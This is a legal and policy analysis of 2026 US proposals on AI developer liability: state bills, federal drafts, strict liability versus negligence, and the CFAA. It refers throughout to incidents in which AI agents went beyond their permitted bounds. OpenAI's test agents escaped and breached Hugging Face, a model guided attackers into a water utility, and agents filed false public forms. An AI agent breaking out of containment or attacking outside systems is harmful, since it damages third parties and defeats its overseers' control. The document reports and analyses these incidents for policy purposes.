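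A friendly FTC could give Amodei only part of what he wants, because a promise by the agencies not to sue would not stop a customer from suing. Full protection has to come from Congress. An article in the legal publication Lawfare suggests that Congress create a safe harbour for safety work (immunity for companies that meet set conditions), or copy the existing antitrust exemption for companies that share cybersecurity information. As a smaller step, it suggests that the agencies state in published guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

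### OpenAI's Illinois bill

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, is the closest to the exemption Bessent described. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported it. According to the Wired report, which Miller (2026) quotes in *It's just a bill*, OpenAI had until then mostly limited itself to opposing bills that could have made AI labs liable, and several policy experts thought SB 3444 was more extreme than anything OpenAI had backed before.

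The bill concerned "critical harms" from the most powerful models. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists three kinds: an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, an event that destroys at least $1 billion worth of property, and the use of AI to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. PPC Land repeats Wired's assessment that this would probably include models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

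To gain protection, a developer had to meet two conditions. It must not have caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly", a phrase that The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios* quotes from the bill, and it must have published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. There were easier ways to meet the second condition. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, notes that a developer could instead agree to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements or sign a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. A developer could also skip the protocol for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated.

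The first condition matters most because it leaves out negligence. A victim who could prove only negligence would have recovered nothing from a developer that also met the second condition.

The threshold also meant that a developer could owe less for causing more damage. If a developer carelessly let an agent destroy $900 million worth of equipment, the bill would not apply, and the owners could sue for the full amount. If the same mistake destroyed $1.1 billion worth, a developer with the required documents would owe nothing. The bill would not have protected OpenAI from liability for the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

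The Illinois bill does not appear to have become law. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass in a state that had been a leader on AI regulation. Wright still described it as a bill in mid-September. In October, journalists listing state laws on frontier AI named a different Illinois measure, SB 315.

Anthropic supported a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261. Fortune reports that the bill would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans, created a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic's support for the bill suggests that the company was not seeking a general exemption from liability.

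### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June Anthropic published a policy framework that called for mandatory testing of advanced models and for government power to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says Anthropic confirmed that the draft represented the June framework.

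Most of the draft concerns testing models and stopping dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models. The labs could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of these kinds would have 72 hours to report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and that no other agency could suspend one.

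In the Illinois bill, a loss of $1 billion triggered the developer's protection from lawsuits, whereas in Anthropic's draft the prospect of a loss that large lets the government step in. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the threshold "does not absolve companies of liability", in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces with hostile commentary in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino also said that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability". Common law, which judges have built up case by case, includes negligence. If courts read the draft as Cimino does, Hugging Face could still sue over a breach like the one in July.

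The draft would still override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Victims often rely on such disclosures to find out what a company knew, so they could be worse off unless the federal rules required at least as much disclosure. Cimino's assurance about common law also does not clearly cover a state statute that makes developers pay for break-ins, though he said that any ambiguity in the draft's wording favours the states.

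Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes another limit, which is that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Civil courts can sometimes order a defendant to stop a dangerous activity as well as pay for the damage. Under the draft, a victim might still be able to sue for money but not to get such an order from a state court. Hashim also objects that the federal court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, with no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

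Cimino promised to revise the wording on state law and said the thresholds probably needed another look. He defended overriding some state law by pointing to federal rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, but the two lead to different results for victims. In 1984, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, the Supreme Court held that the estate of a worker contaminated with plutonium could seek punitive damages under state law, even though the federal government regulates nuclear safety. In 2008, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, it ruled that federal approval of a high-risk device blocks most state claims that the device was unsafe. Anthropic's draft, as Cimino describes it, follows the nuclear example. A congressional committee could move it closer to the medical device example by changing a few words.

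By late November, Amodei wanted more than the draft contained. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The principles do not include protection from lawsuits.

### The case for limiting liability

Developers have a reasonable case for some limits, and it is strongest when somebody else misuses their model. Imagine a model that helps laboratories find new drugs. It would earn its developer $40 million and bring patients $300 million worth of benefit that nobody pays the developer for. Criminals might also misuse it, with an expected cost of $60 million. Releasing it is worth

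$40 million + $300 million − $60 million = $280 million

to everyone taken together. But a developer that had to pay for all the misuse would expect to lose $20 million, so it would keep the model to itself. Careful design doesn't solve this if the dangerous knowledge and the useful knowledge are the same.

State laws raise another problem because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build a separate version for Illinois. Some differences are only a nuisance. If one state requires an incident report within three days and another within fifteen, the company can send both within three. Differences are harder to handle when juries in different states disagree about whether the same safeguard was good enough. SB 3444 was at least consistent with this concern, because it would have lapsed once overlapping federal rules took effect.

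Developers can also argue that following a safety standard should count in their favor in court. A jury that has just heard about a disaster may struggle to see how unlikely it looked beforehand. Companies would also have less reason to support a standard if those that fully met it faced the same claims as those that ignored it. The New American reports that Jamie Radice, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended the Illinois approach as focused on reducing the risk of serious harm.

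The reply is that negligence law already gives credit for compliance, since courts usually accept it as evidence of reasonable care. The victim can still argue that the standard was out of date, or that the company knew of a danger the standard didn't cover. A shield like the one in SB 3444 prevents the victim from making these arguments. The extra protection therefore goes mainly to companies that complied on paper but were careless, although careful companies would also save on legal fees.

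SB 3444 would have set a weak standard, because the developer would have written its own protocol. The New American objects that the developer's liability would have depended less on outcomes than on whether it had followed the right steps. A published protocol would not have helped much on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff saw the alert and let the test continue. The misuse argument doesn't justify the bill either, because the shield would also have covered a developer whose own agent did $1 billion worth of damage while under the developer's control.

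A narrower law could meet most of the developers' concerns. It might protect a developer from claims over a criminal's misuse if the developer had followed a demanding standard written by someone else, while leaving the developer fully liable for harm caused by its own tests.

### How far Bessent's charge fits each company

Bessent was partly right about OpenAI. Five months before he testified, the company supported a bill to exempt AI developers from liability for the largest accidents. But the bill covered only one state, kept liability for recklessness and didn't change liability for smaller accidents, so "a blank check" is too strong.

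Bessent's charge that AI labs want to be exempt from paying for harm is mostly wrong about Anthropic. The company asked for an antitrust waiver, backed a bill that would have made developers liable for harm to children, and says its federal draft keeps common-law claims. The draft's limits on state law deserve suspicion, but they don't exempt developers from paying for harm. Bessent's other complaint, that the labs want to write rules that suit themselves, is stronger because the draft lets them pay their own evaluators. Amodei had already answered that complaint in August, when he said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the largest companies and help smaller ones (Fortune, 2026).

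There is much less evidence of what the other developers have asked for. Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, which is not a request for immunity. The Illinois bill would probably have protected Google, xAI and Meta, but that does not show that any of them asked for it.

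## The case for new legislation

Many critics of the administration agree with Bessent that developers should pay for the harm their agents do, but doubt that existing law will make them. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, said it is possible that "no one could be liable under current law" if an agent did something for which a person could go to prison (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

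The critics disagree about what Congress should add. Some want stronger liability, which would make it easier to win a case after an accident. Others want duties that apply before anyone is hurt, such as audits, incident reports and a working off switch. Some members of Congress have backed both.

The legal research organisation LawAI made a general case for legislation in a statement to senators when Chuck Schumer was majority leader. It expected existing liability law to work well in some respects but to do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI. It also warned that courts might respond slowly because they can rule only on the cases in front of them. A lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach could easily last for years, whereas OpenAI restarted its hacking tests three days after its agents knocked out an internal service.

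### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On 30 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He argued that an agent is a product, and that if a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he wants product liability standards for AI developers.

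The bill that Hawley announced with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, is narrower than this comparison suggests, because it deals only with hacking. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA to make both developers and "operators", roughly what others in this debate call deployers, liable in criminal and civil cases. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists the main provisions. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss.

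Roll Call describes the operator's standard more simply, as reckless deployment. The two versions could lead to different verdicts. Suppose a small business turns off an agent's safety settings because they slow it down, without thinking about what the agent might do to suppliers' computers. That may be reckless, but it is harder to say that the business knew what it was running.

Under the bill, a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that the agents in the Hugging Face breach could hack, since it was running ExploitGym to measure how well they did it. The case would depend on whether OpenAI's containment was reasonable, and both sides would again argue about the alert of 27 June.

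The criminal provision is unusually harsh if 葉's summary is accurate. "Should have known" is the language of negligence, and American law rarely imprisons people for ordinary carelessness unless somebody dies. 葉 reports that Murphy said executives could face jail if their products did damage. An engineer who chose a safeguard in good faith would have reason to worry that a jury might find it inadequate. A court might well read a stricter mental requirement into the statute, as American courts often do with criminal laws that leave the point unclear.

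Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general could enforce the bill, so states could bring a case even if the Trump administration preferred not to. The CFAA already lets victims sue in some cases for compensation and for a court order to stop the conduct, and a civil claim under the amended act would probably take the same form.

A developer's two obvious defences would be that its safeguards were reasonable and that it had no reason to expect its agent could hack. The second will be hard to maintain if the agent writes good software, because the two skills overlap so much.

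The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out that the CFAA already contains a recklessness provision, which might apply to a company that disables an AI model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. The bill may therefore add less than its sponsors suggest, although it would help close the CFAA's gap for cases where nobody intended a hack. The bill would probably not cover the false homicide tip or the visa applications, because in both cases the agent filled in a public form, which is a nuisance but not much like breaking into a computer.

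Reports conflict on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they had announced plans to do so. Hawley's own press release, which Targeted News Service carried, says that they "announced" the legislation. A senator who had just introduced a bill would normally say so, which makes LaCasse's version more likely.

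Hawley had already proposed a broader bill in 2025 with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. Their AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI products. The text on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* page has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers, and another on contract terms that unfairly limit liability. The bill would also require foreign AI suppliers to register a person or firm in the United States as an agent to receive court papers. Without such a rule, a victim who could win against an American company might be unable even to start a case against a Chinese one.

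### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, which would go further. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, a standard known as strict liability.

Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. An example of a third party is Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI about the agents and no say in how the test ran. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the remedy as damages.

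Suppose a hotel buys an AI agent to handle its orders, and the agent wipes a laundry company's customer records. To win a negligence case against the developer, the laundry would have to find something the developer should have done differently, probably by hiring an expert to read thousands of pages of training and test records. Under strict liability, it would have to prove only that the agent wiped the records and how much money it lost as a result. The developer could still dispute both points or blame the hotel's instructions. Strict liability does not by itself settle how the developer and the hotel would divide the damages.

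In a press release, Trahan called the CLAIM Act a discussion draft, a text that a member of Congress circulates for comment before introducing a bill. Its wording could change substantially.

In a summary of its model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes strict liability for the developers of the most advanced models, with private lawsuits, class actions and civil penalties. A less conspicuous but important clause would void any contract that forces someone else to indemnify the developer, meaning to repay whatever the developer has to pay out. Without that clause, a developer could require every customer to cover its losses, and a law aimed at a large AI company would end up making customers such as hotels pay.

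The model bill also bans waivers of liability and forced arbitration, which keeps disputes out of court. These bans would help a developer's customers more than outsiders like the laundry, which never signed anything. Victims would have six years to sue from the day they discovered the injury. Counting from discovery is sensible because even a developer can be slow to learn what its model did. In one incident, Anthropic took seven months to find out that its model had entered somebody's system.

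According to the summary, AI developers face "almost none of the accountability we demand of far less dangerous activities". This is overstated, since negligence and product liability already apply to them in principle. The same document says those claims would remain in place.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, offered senators a more limited version. LaCasse reports that he recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI leads to serious physical injury or death. He also wanted to give consumers a new right to sue under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. Roll Call reports that he told the senators the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, and praised it for that. His proposal would leave the Hugging Face breach to negligence or the CFAA, because nobody was injured. It would be easier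 to pass than the CLAIM Act but would help fewer people.

### What strict liability adds to negligence

Strict liability and negligence often lead a company to take the same precautions. The following example is illustrative, and all its figures are invented. A developer is about to run a risky test that has a 2% chance of causing a $5 billion loss to outsiders. For $10 million it could improve the isolation of the test and cut that chance to 1%. The precaution saves

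(0.02 − 0.01) × $5 billion = $50 million

in expectation. Since $50 million is more than $10 million, leaving the precaution out is negligent under Learned Hand's formula. A developer that expects to lose in court will spend the $10 million under either rule.

The rules have different effects once the developer has taken every precaution that a court knows about. Suppose its engineers suspect that a $20 million research project, unknown outside the company, would reduce the remaining risk from 1% to 0.4%. If the accident happens, the victims' lawyers cannot fault the developer for not carrying out the project, because they don't know of it, and the court finds that the developer took reasonable care.

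| What the developer does | Spending on precautions | Expected loss to outsiders | Developer's expected cost under negligence | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Better isolation | $10 million | $50 million | $10 million | $60 million |
| Better isolation and the research project | $30 million | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |

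Under negligence, the developer does best to improve only the isolation. Under strict liability, it does best to pay for the research as well, because the $20 million project saves it $30 million in expected damages. Strict liability creates this incentive without requiring a judge to understand the project.

The law professor Mark Grady described the underlying problem in *Untaken Precautions* (1989). In practice, the injured person names a specific precaution the defendant failed to take, and the court decides whether the defendant should have taken it, rather than working out the ideal level of care and comparing the defendant with it. This works reasonably well for a wet shop floor, where the precaution is obvious, but much less well for an AI agent that gets out through a weakness nobody had found, when the most useful precaution might have been a year of research into how such agents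 behave.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell identified another difference between the two rules. Courts applying a negligence rule ask how carefully someone did something, but seldom whether they should have done it so often, or at all. Suppose the test in the example were worth $40 million to the developer. Under a negligence rule, the developer would make a $30 million profit after paying for better isolation. But even with every precaution in place, the test would cost more than it is worth once losses to outsiders are included. Under strict liability, the developer would cancel the test or look for a cheaper way to learn the same thing.

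All of this assumes that the developer could pay $5 billion.

### Weil's argument and its critics

Weil applied this reasoning to AI in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. (Tort law is the part of civil law that deals with wrongs such as negligence.) He observes that AI companies impose risks on people who have no dealings with them and receive none of the profit. The companies will take too few precautions unless the law makes them bear the cost of those risks.

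Weil thinks negligence law would help but is too narrow. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably safe, so a developer could follow the best available practice and still create a serious risk. Product liability has a similar weakness, because a victim claiming a bad design must usually point to a better one that was available at the time. If none existed, the victim may lose, and the developer had little financial reason to invent one.

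Weil's remedy is to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Judges could do this without waiting for Congress. The American Law Institute's most recent restatement of tort law, which courts often follow, sets two conditions for this classification. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. He also proposes punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

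The obvious difficulty is common use, because people use AI models at work every day. A defender of the proposal can reply that only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, just as few people make explosives even though many use roads built with them. This reply seems right for training models but less convincing for everyday uses, such as a hotel using an agent to order towels.

Judges would also have to accept that the risk is highly significant. The known incidents of 2026 did little lasting damage, and AI experts disagree about how likely a disaster is. The restatement also focuses on physical harm, so copied files and stolen credentials may not count. Legislation like the CLAIM Act could settle these points directly, which is a good reason to prefer it to waiting for a favorable ruling.

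Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argued for negligence in his 2024 essay *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. He prefers it because it focuses courts on how the people who build and manage AI systems behaved. A strict liability trial over the Hugging Face breach might never mention the on-call staff, but a negligence trial would produce a public ruling on whether they should have stopped the run, and other developers could learn from that ruling.

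This is a drawback of strict liability, though probably a smaller one than it appears. Most lawsuits settle before any ruling, so people learn less from negligence cases than textbooks imply. A developer that pays for every accident also has its own reasons to investigate what went wrong. And victims can sue under both strict liability and negligence if the new law preserves negligence claims, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would.

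A more serious objection, which also underlies the developers' own case for limits, is that a company that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back a useful model. Negligence reduces this problem because a careful company isn't liable. Weil's supporters could answer that the government should reward valuable research directly, through grants or prizes, and still hold companies liable for accidents. That could work in theory, but Congress may enact the liability without the rewards.

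Congress could limit strict liability to the risks that justify it. Under the existing rule, a company that transports dynamite by lorry is strictly liable if the dynamite explodes, but liable only for negligence if the lorry hits a pedestrian. Congress could draw a similar line for AI, applying strict liability when an agent escapes its operator's control or attacks a computer, and negligence when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. The line would be hard to draw in places, but it would remove much of the fear that every mistake by a popular product will end in court.

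### Duties before harm

Even with stronger liability, courts can act only after someone is injured and sues. 葉 reports that at the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described a case in which an AI model guided attackers into a water utility's control network and tried to launch more than 2,800 login attacks. If such an attack poisoned a town's water, damages would help the survivors, but most people would rather the government had required someone to check the model first.

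The strongest argument for legal duties that apply before harm occurs is that some losses are too large or permanent for compensation to make up for. Democrats at the hearing focused on mandatory standards and reviews. According to Roll Call, Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order them to do so when a system might cause catastrophic harm, according to the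 Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Companies would also have to report certain serious incidents.

A shutdown would be the most drastic option. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security would have to determine that a covered incident had occurred before directing a "proportionate response", which could include limiting access to a system or restricting what it can do. Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* reports that the bill would add these powers to the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

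Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare* reports that the bill applies to AI firms with at least $500 million in revenue or models that used $100 million worth of computing power. It gives the maximum fine as $20 million a day, while Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives it as $20 million per violation. Only a daily fine would deter a very large developer. For a company at the revenue threshold, a single $20 million fine is 4% of a year's revenue, while daily fines would equal the whole year's revenue in 25 days.

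A shutdown order probably would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not connect its test with the breach until a week after the intrusion ended. The government can't order a company to stop an agent that neither of them knows about. The reporting duty might have helped more if it had covered the outage of 4 July and an official had asked why OpenAI planned to restart its tests three days later. But that outage affected only OpenAI's own systems, and a company might reasonably have thought it too minor to report.

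A shutdown requirement also depends on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model itself, so anyone can run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. A shutdown is at least technically possible for "closed-weight" models, which stay on their developers' systems. Lieu argued on 6 August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

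Other proposals rely more on supervision before an incident. In June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. Those that failed to comply would face civil penalties and court orders, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). Trahan evidently sees audits and strict liability as complementary.

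Hawley also supports both approaches. According to Roll Call, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill requiring the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. The programme would assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", a term that includes loss of control and hostile foreign use, but also serious damage to competition and the labour market. A programme that tests for all of these might not test for any of them well.

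Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on 7 October, the same day as Trahan's CLAIM draft. Law360 describes it as a comprehensive plan to address "catastrophic" risks from AI. The framework sets out what Cantwell wants a law to do and has no legal force, but her committee post gives it some weight because the committee handles much of the Senate's work on technology.

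Senate negotiators were already trying to combine the two approaches in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A negligence claim starts with a duty of care, so writing one into federal law could help victims. But the bill could also hurt them if its override of state law extended to ordinary negligence claims.

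Witnesses at the September hearing wanted outsiders to see more of what happens inside the companies. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the testing organisation Apollo Research, called for outside researchers to have employee-level access and for models to produce a readable record of their reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted companies to disclose incident logs and how much computing power they use for safety research, LaCasse reports. Officials could read such records before an accident, and victims' lawyers could use them afterwards.

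Written rules can also help victims prove negligence. In many US states, a company that breaks a safety statute is automatically negligent if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. Suppose a law required developers to stop a hacking test as soon as an agent reached the internet. A victim could then prove negligence by showing that the developer let the test continue after that, without having to establish what a reasonable AI company would have done. People who want the courts to make AI companies act safely therefore have a reason to want some rules.

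A British House of Commons committee argued for duties that apply before harm occurs in *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report. As the title suggests, supporters of such rules don't accept that safety must come at the expense of growth. For example, a hospital may buy an AI agent sooner if somebody independent has checked it. The report doesn't bind the government, which normally replies to a committee within two months.

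### The administration's reply

The administration answers that new rules protect the largest companies from competition and slow the country down. Bessent made the first point when he warned about regulatory capture. Audits would burden a start-up more than a large developer, which also has the lobbyists to influence what the auditors look for.

Hawley shares the suspicion. "No, to the antitrust exemption," he said at the hearing, and he rejected letting AI companies write their own regulations, according to LaCasse. His liability bill would at least impose few costs on a start-up whose agents cannot hack. The shutdown bill's thresholds leave out most small companies, but they would still cover a new company that raised enough money to train a $100 million model, which is the kind most likely to challenge OpenAI or Anthropic.

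The argument about speed usually comes with a warning about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told the hearing that "what we don't want to do is fall behind China", and Rick Scott of Florida made a similar point, Roll Call reports. Kokotajlo answered that requirements to spend less on making AI improve itself could slow China's progress too. That claim needs more support than he gave it, because Chinese developers would be free to keep going while American ones held back.

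Delaying a model's release has a cost, which advocates of safety rules sometimes overlook. Suppose a new model would bring its users $3 billion in benefits a year, and a compulsory test delays it by a month. The delay costs $250 million. If the test guards against a $5 billion accident, it must cut the chance of that accident by at least five percentage points to be worth the wait, and few tests do that. For a $500 billion disaster, a cut of 0.05 percentage points would be enough. The administration's reply is therefore fairly persuasive against heavy rules for ordinary accidents, but weak against testing for the worst ones.

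This objection is also weaker against the liability bills than against the safety rules, because neither the Hawley-Murphy bill nor the CLAIM Act would require a company to ask permission before releasing a model. Both would go some way towards making developers "liable for what they build and generate", as Bessent said he wanted. An administration that trusts lawsuits more than inspections could consistently support either bill.

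Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by 6 December. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

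## Whether federal authorities can act against a developer whose agent breaks the law

Unless Congress passes one of these bills, federal officials can act against an AI developer only under existing laws. The two most relevant are the CFAA, which the Justice Department enforces, and the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces. Trump's claim that the government can already prosecute AI companies is true if somebody at the company meant to break into a computer. It is probably wrong about the known incidents of 2026, because nobody seems to have intended a break-in. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence.

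### The offences in the CFAA

The CFAA protects federal computers, bank computers and computers connected to the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014). In practice that means almost any machine an AI agent could reach. The statute itself, the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, lists seven groups of offences. Espionage, password trafficking and extortion have little to do with the 2026 incidents, which leaves these:

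| Offence | What must have happened | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information | Someone entered a computer without authorization, or went beyond their authorization, and obtained information | Intentional access |
| Trespass on a government computer | Someone entered a federal agency's non-public computer without authorization | Intentional access |
| Computer fraud | Unauthorised access furthered a fraud and obtained something of value | Knowing access and intent to defraud |
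| Sending harmful code | Someone sent a program or command that caused damage | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| Reckless damage | Unauthorised access caused damage | Intentional access and recklessness about the damage |
| Damage and loss | Unauthorised access caused damage and financial loss | Intentional access only |

None of these covers a person who carelessly lets a program get into someone else's computer. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the information offence, so that people who got into someone else's files by accident would not be criminals.

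Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years for a first offence of intentionally causing damage, and up to five for recklessly causing serious damage. A company convicted of a felony faces a fine of up to $500,000, or up to twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. OpenAI could easily afford a $500,000 fine, but a conviction could still hurt it badly because federal agencies can refuse to give contracts to convicted companies.

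### Access without authorization

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant had not violated the CFAA when he took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court reasoned that he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade him to use it for that purpose. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Someone who uses a stolen password gets past a closed gate, while a public web page has no gate. A federal appeals court relied on that distinction in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), when it found that collecting data from public profiles probably doesn't violate the statute.

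Courts have only begun to apply these ideas to AI agents. The law firm Alston & Bird's advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose AI browser, Comet, shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A judge found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being. That order is on hold while Perplexity appeals.

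The judge in the Perplexity case treated it as an ordinary dispute about computer access and did not require a human to have directed each visit. This weakens the argument that an agent's independence is a complete defence for its developer. But Perplexity wanted Comet to enter Amazon's site, so the case doesn't settle whether a developer is liable when its agent enters a site nobody sent it to.

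### How a company acquires criminal intent

A company can commit any of these crimes, but only if a human being had the intent. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* in 1909, federal courts have treated employees' acts and intentions as the company's own when the employees were doing their jobs and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. If a sales manager uses a stolen password to copy a rival's customer list, the manager's employer is guilty too, even if the company handbook forbids it.

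Prosecutors have sometimes combined what several employees knew to show what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together the knowledge of different bank employees, so that the bank couldn't avoid a law on reporting large cash withdrawals by dividing the work among them. Other courts have been wary of this approach, and it would not help much here. If one person at OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet and another knew that they were good at stealing credentials, combining those facts would not establish an intent to get into Hugging Face.

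The agents cannot supply the intent instead. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested at the September Senate hearing replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the July breach. Ohm said the result would read like an indictment that included a confession. The comparison shows well how serious the conduct was, but the law does not permit the replacement.

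Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, shares this view. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson said in September that when a tool does what somebody told it to, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He was objecting to companies that try to avoid responsibility by talking about their agents as if they were people. Calling an agent a tool makes it easier to hold the company responsible for carelessness. But it makes a hacking charge harder, because a tool has no intentions to attribute to its owner, and nobody told these agents to break into Hugging Face.

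### Recklessness and deliberate ignorance

*AI Gone Rogue*, the Ballard Spahr analysis (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), rests its case against developers on the CFAA's recklessness provision. Recklessness would be much easier to prove than intent. But the provision, as quoted there, applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the government would still have to prove that the unauthorized access was intentional.

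The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same weakness. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed machines he had not meant to harm. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge allowed a claim over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system, but Porsche had meant to send the update. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to attack computers inside the test.

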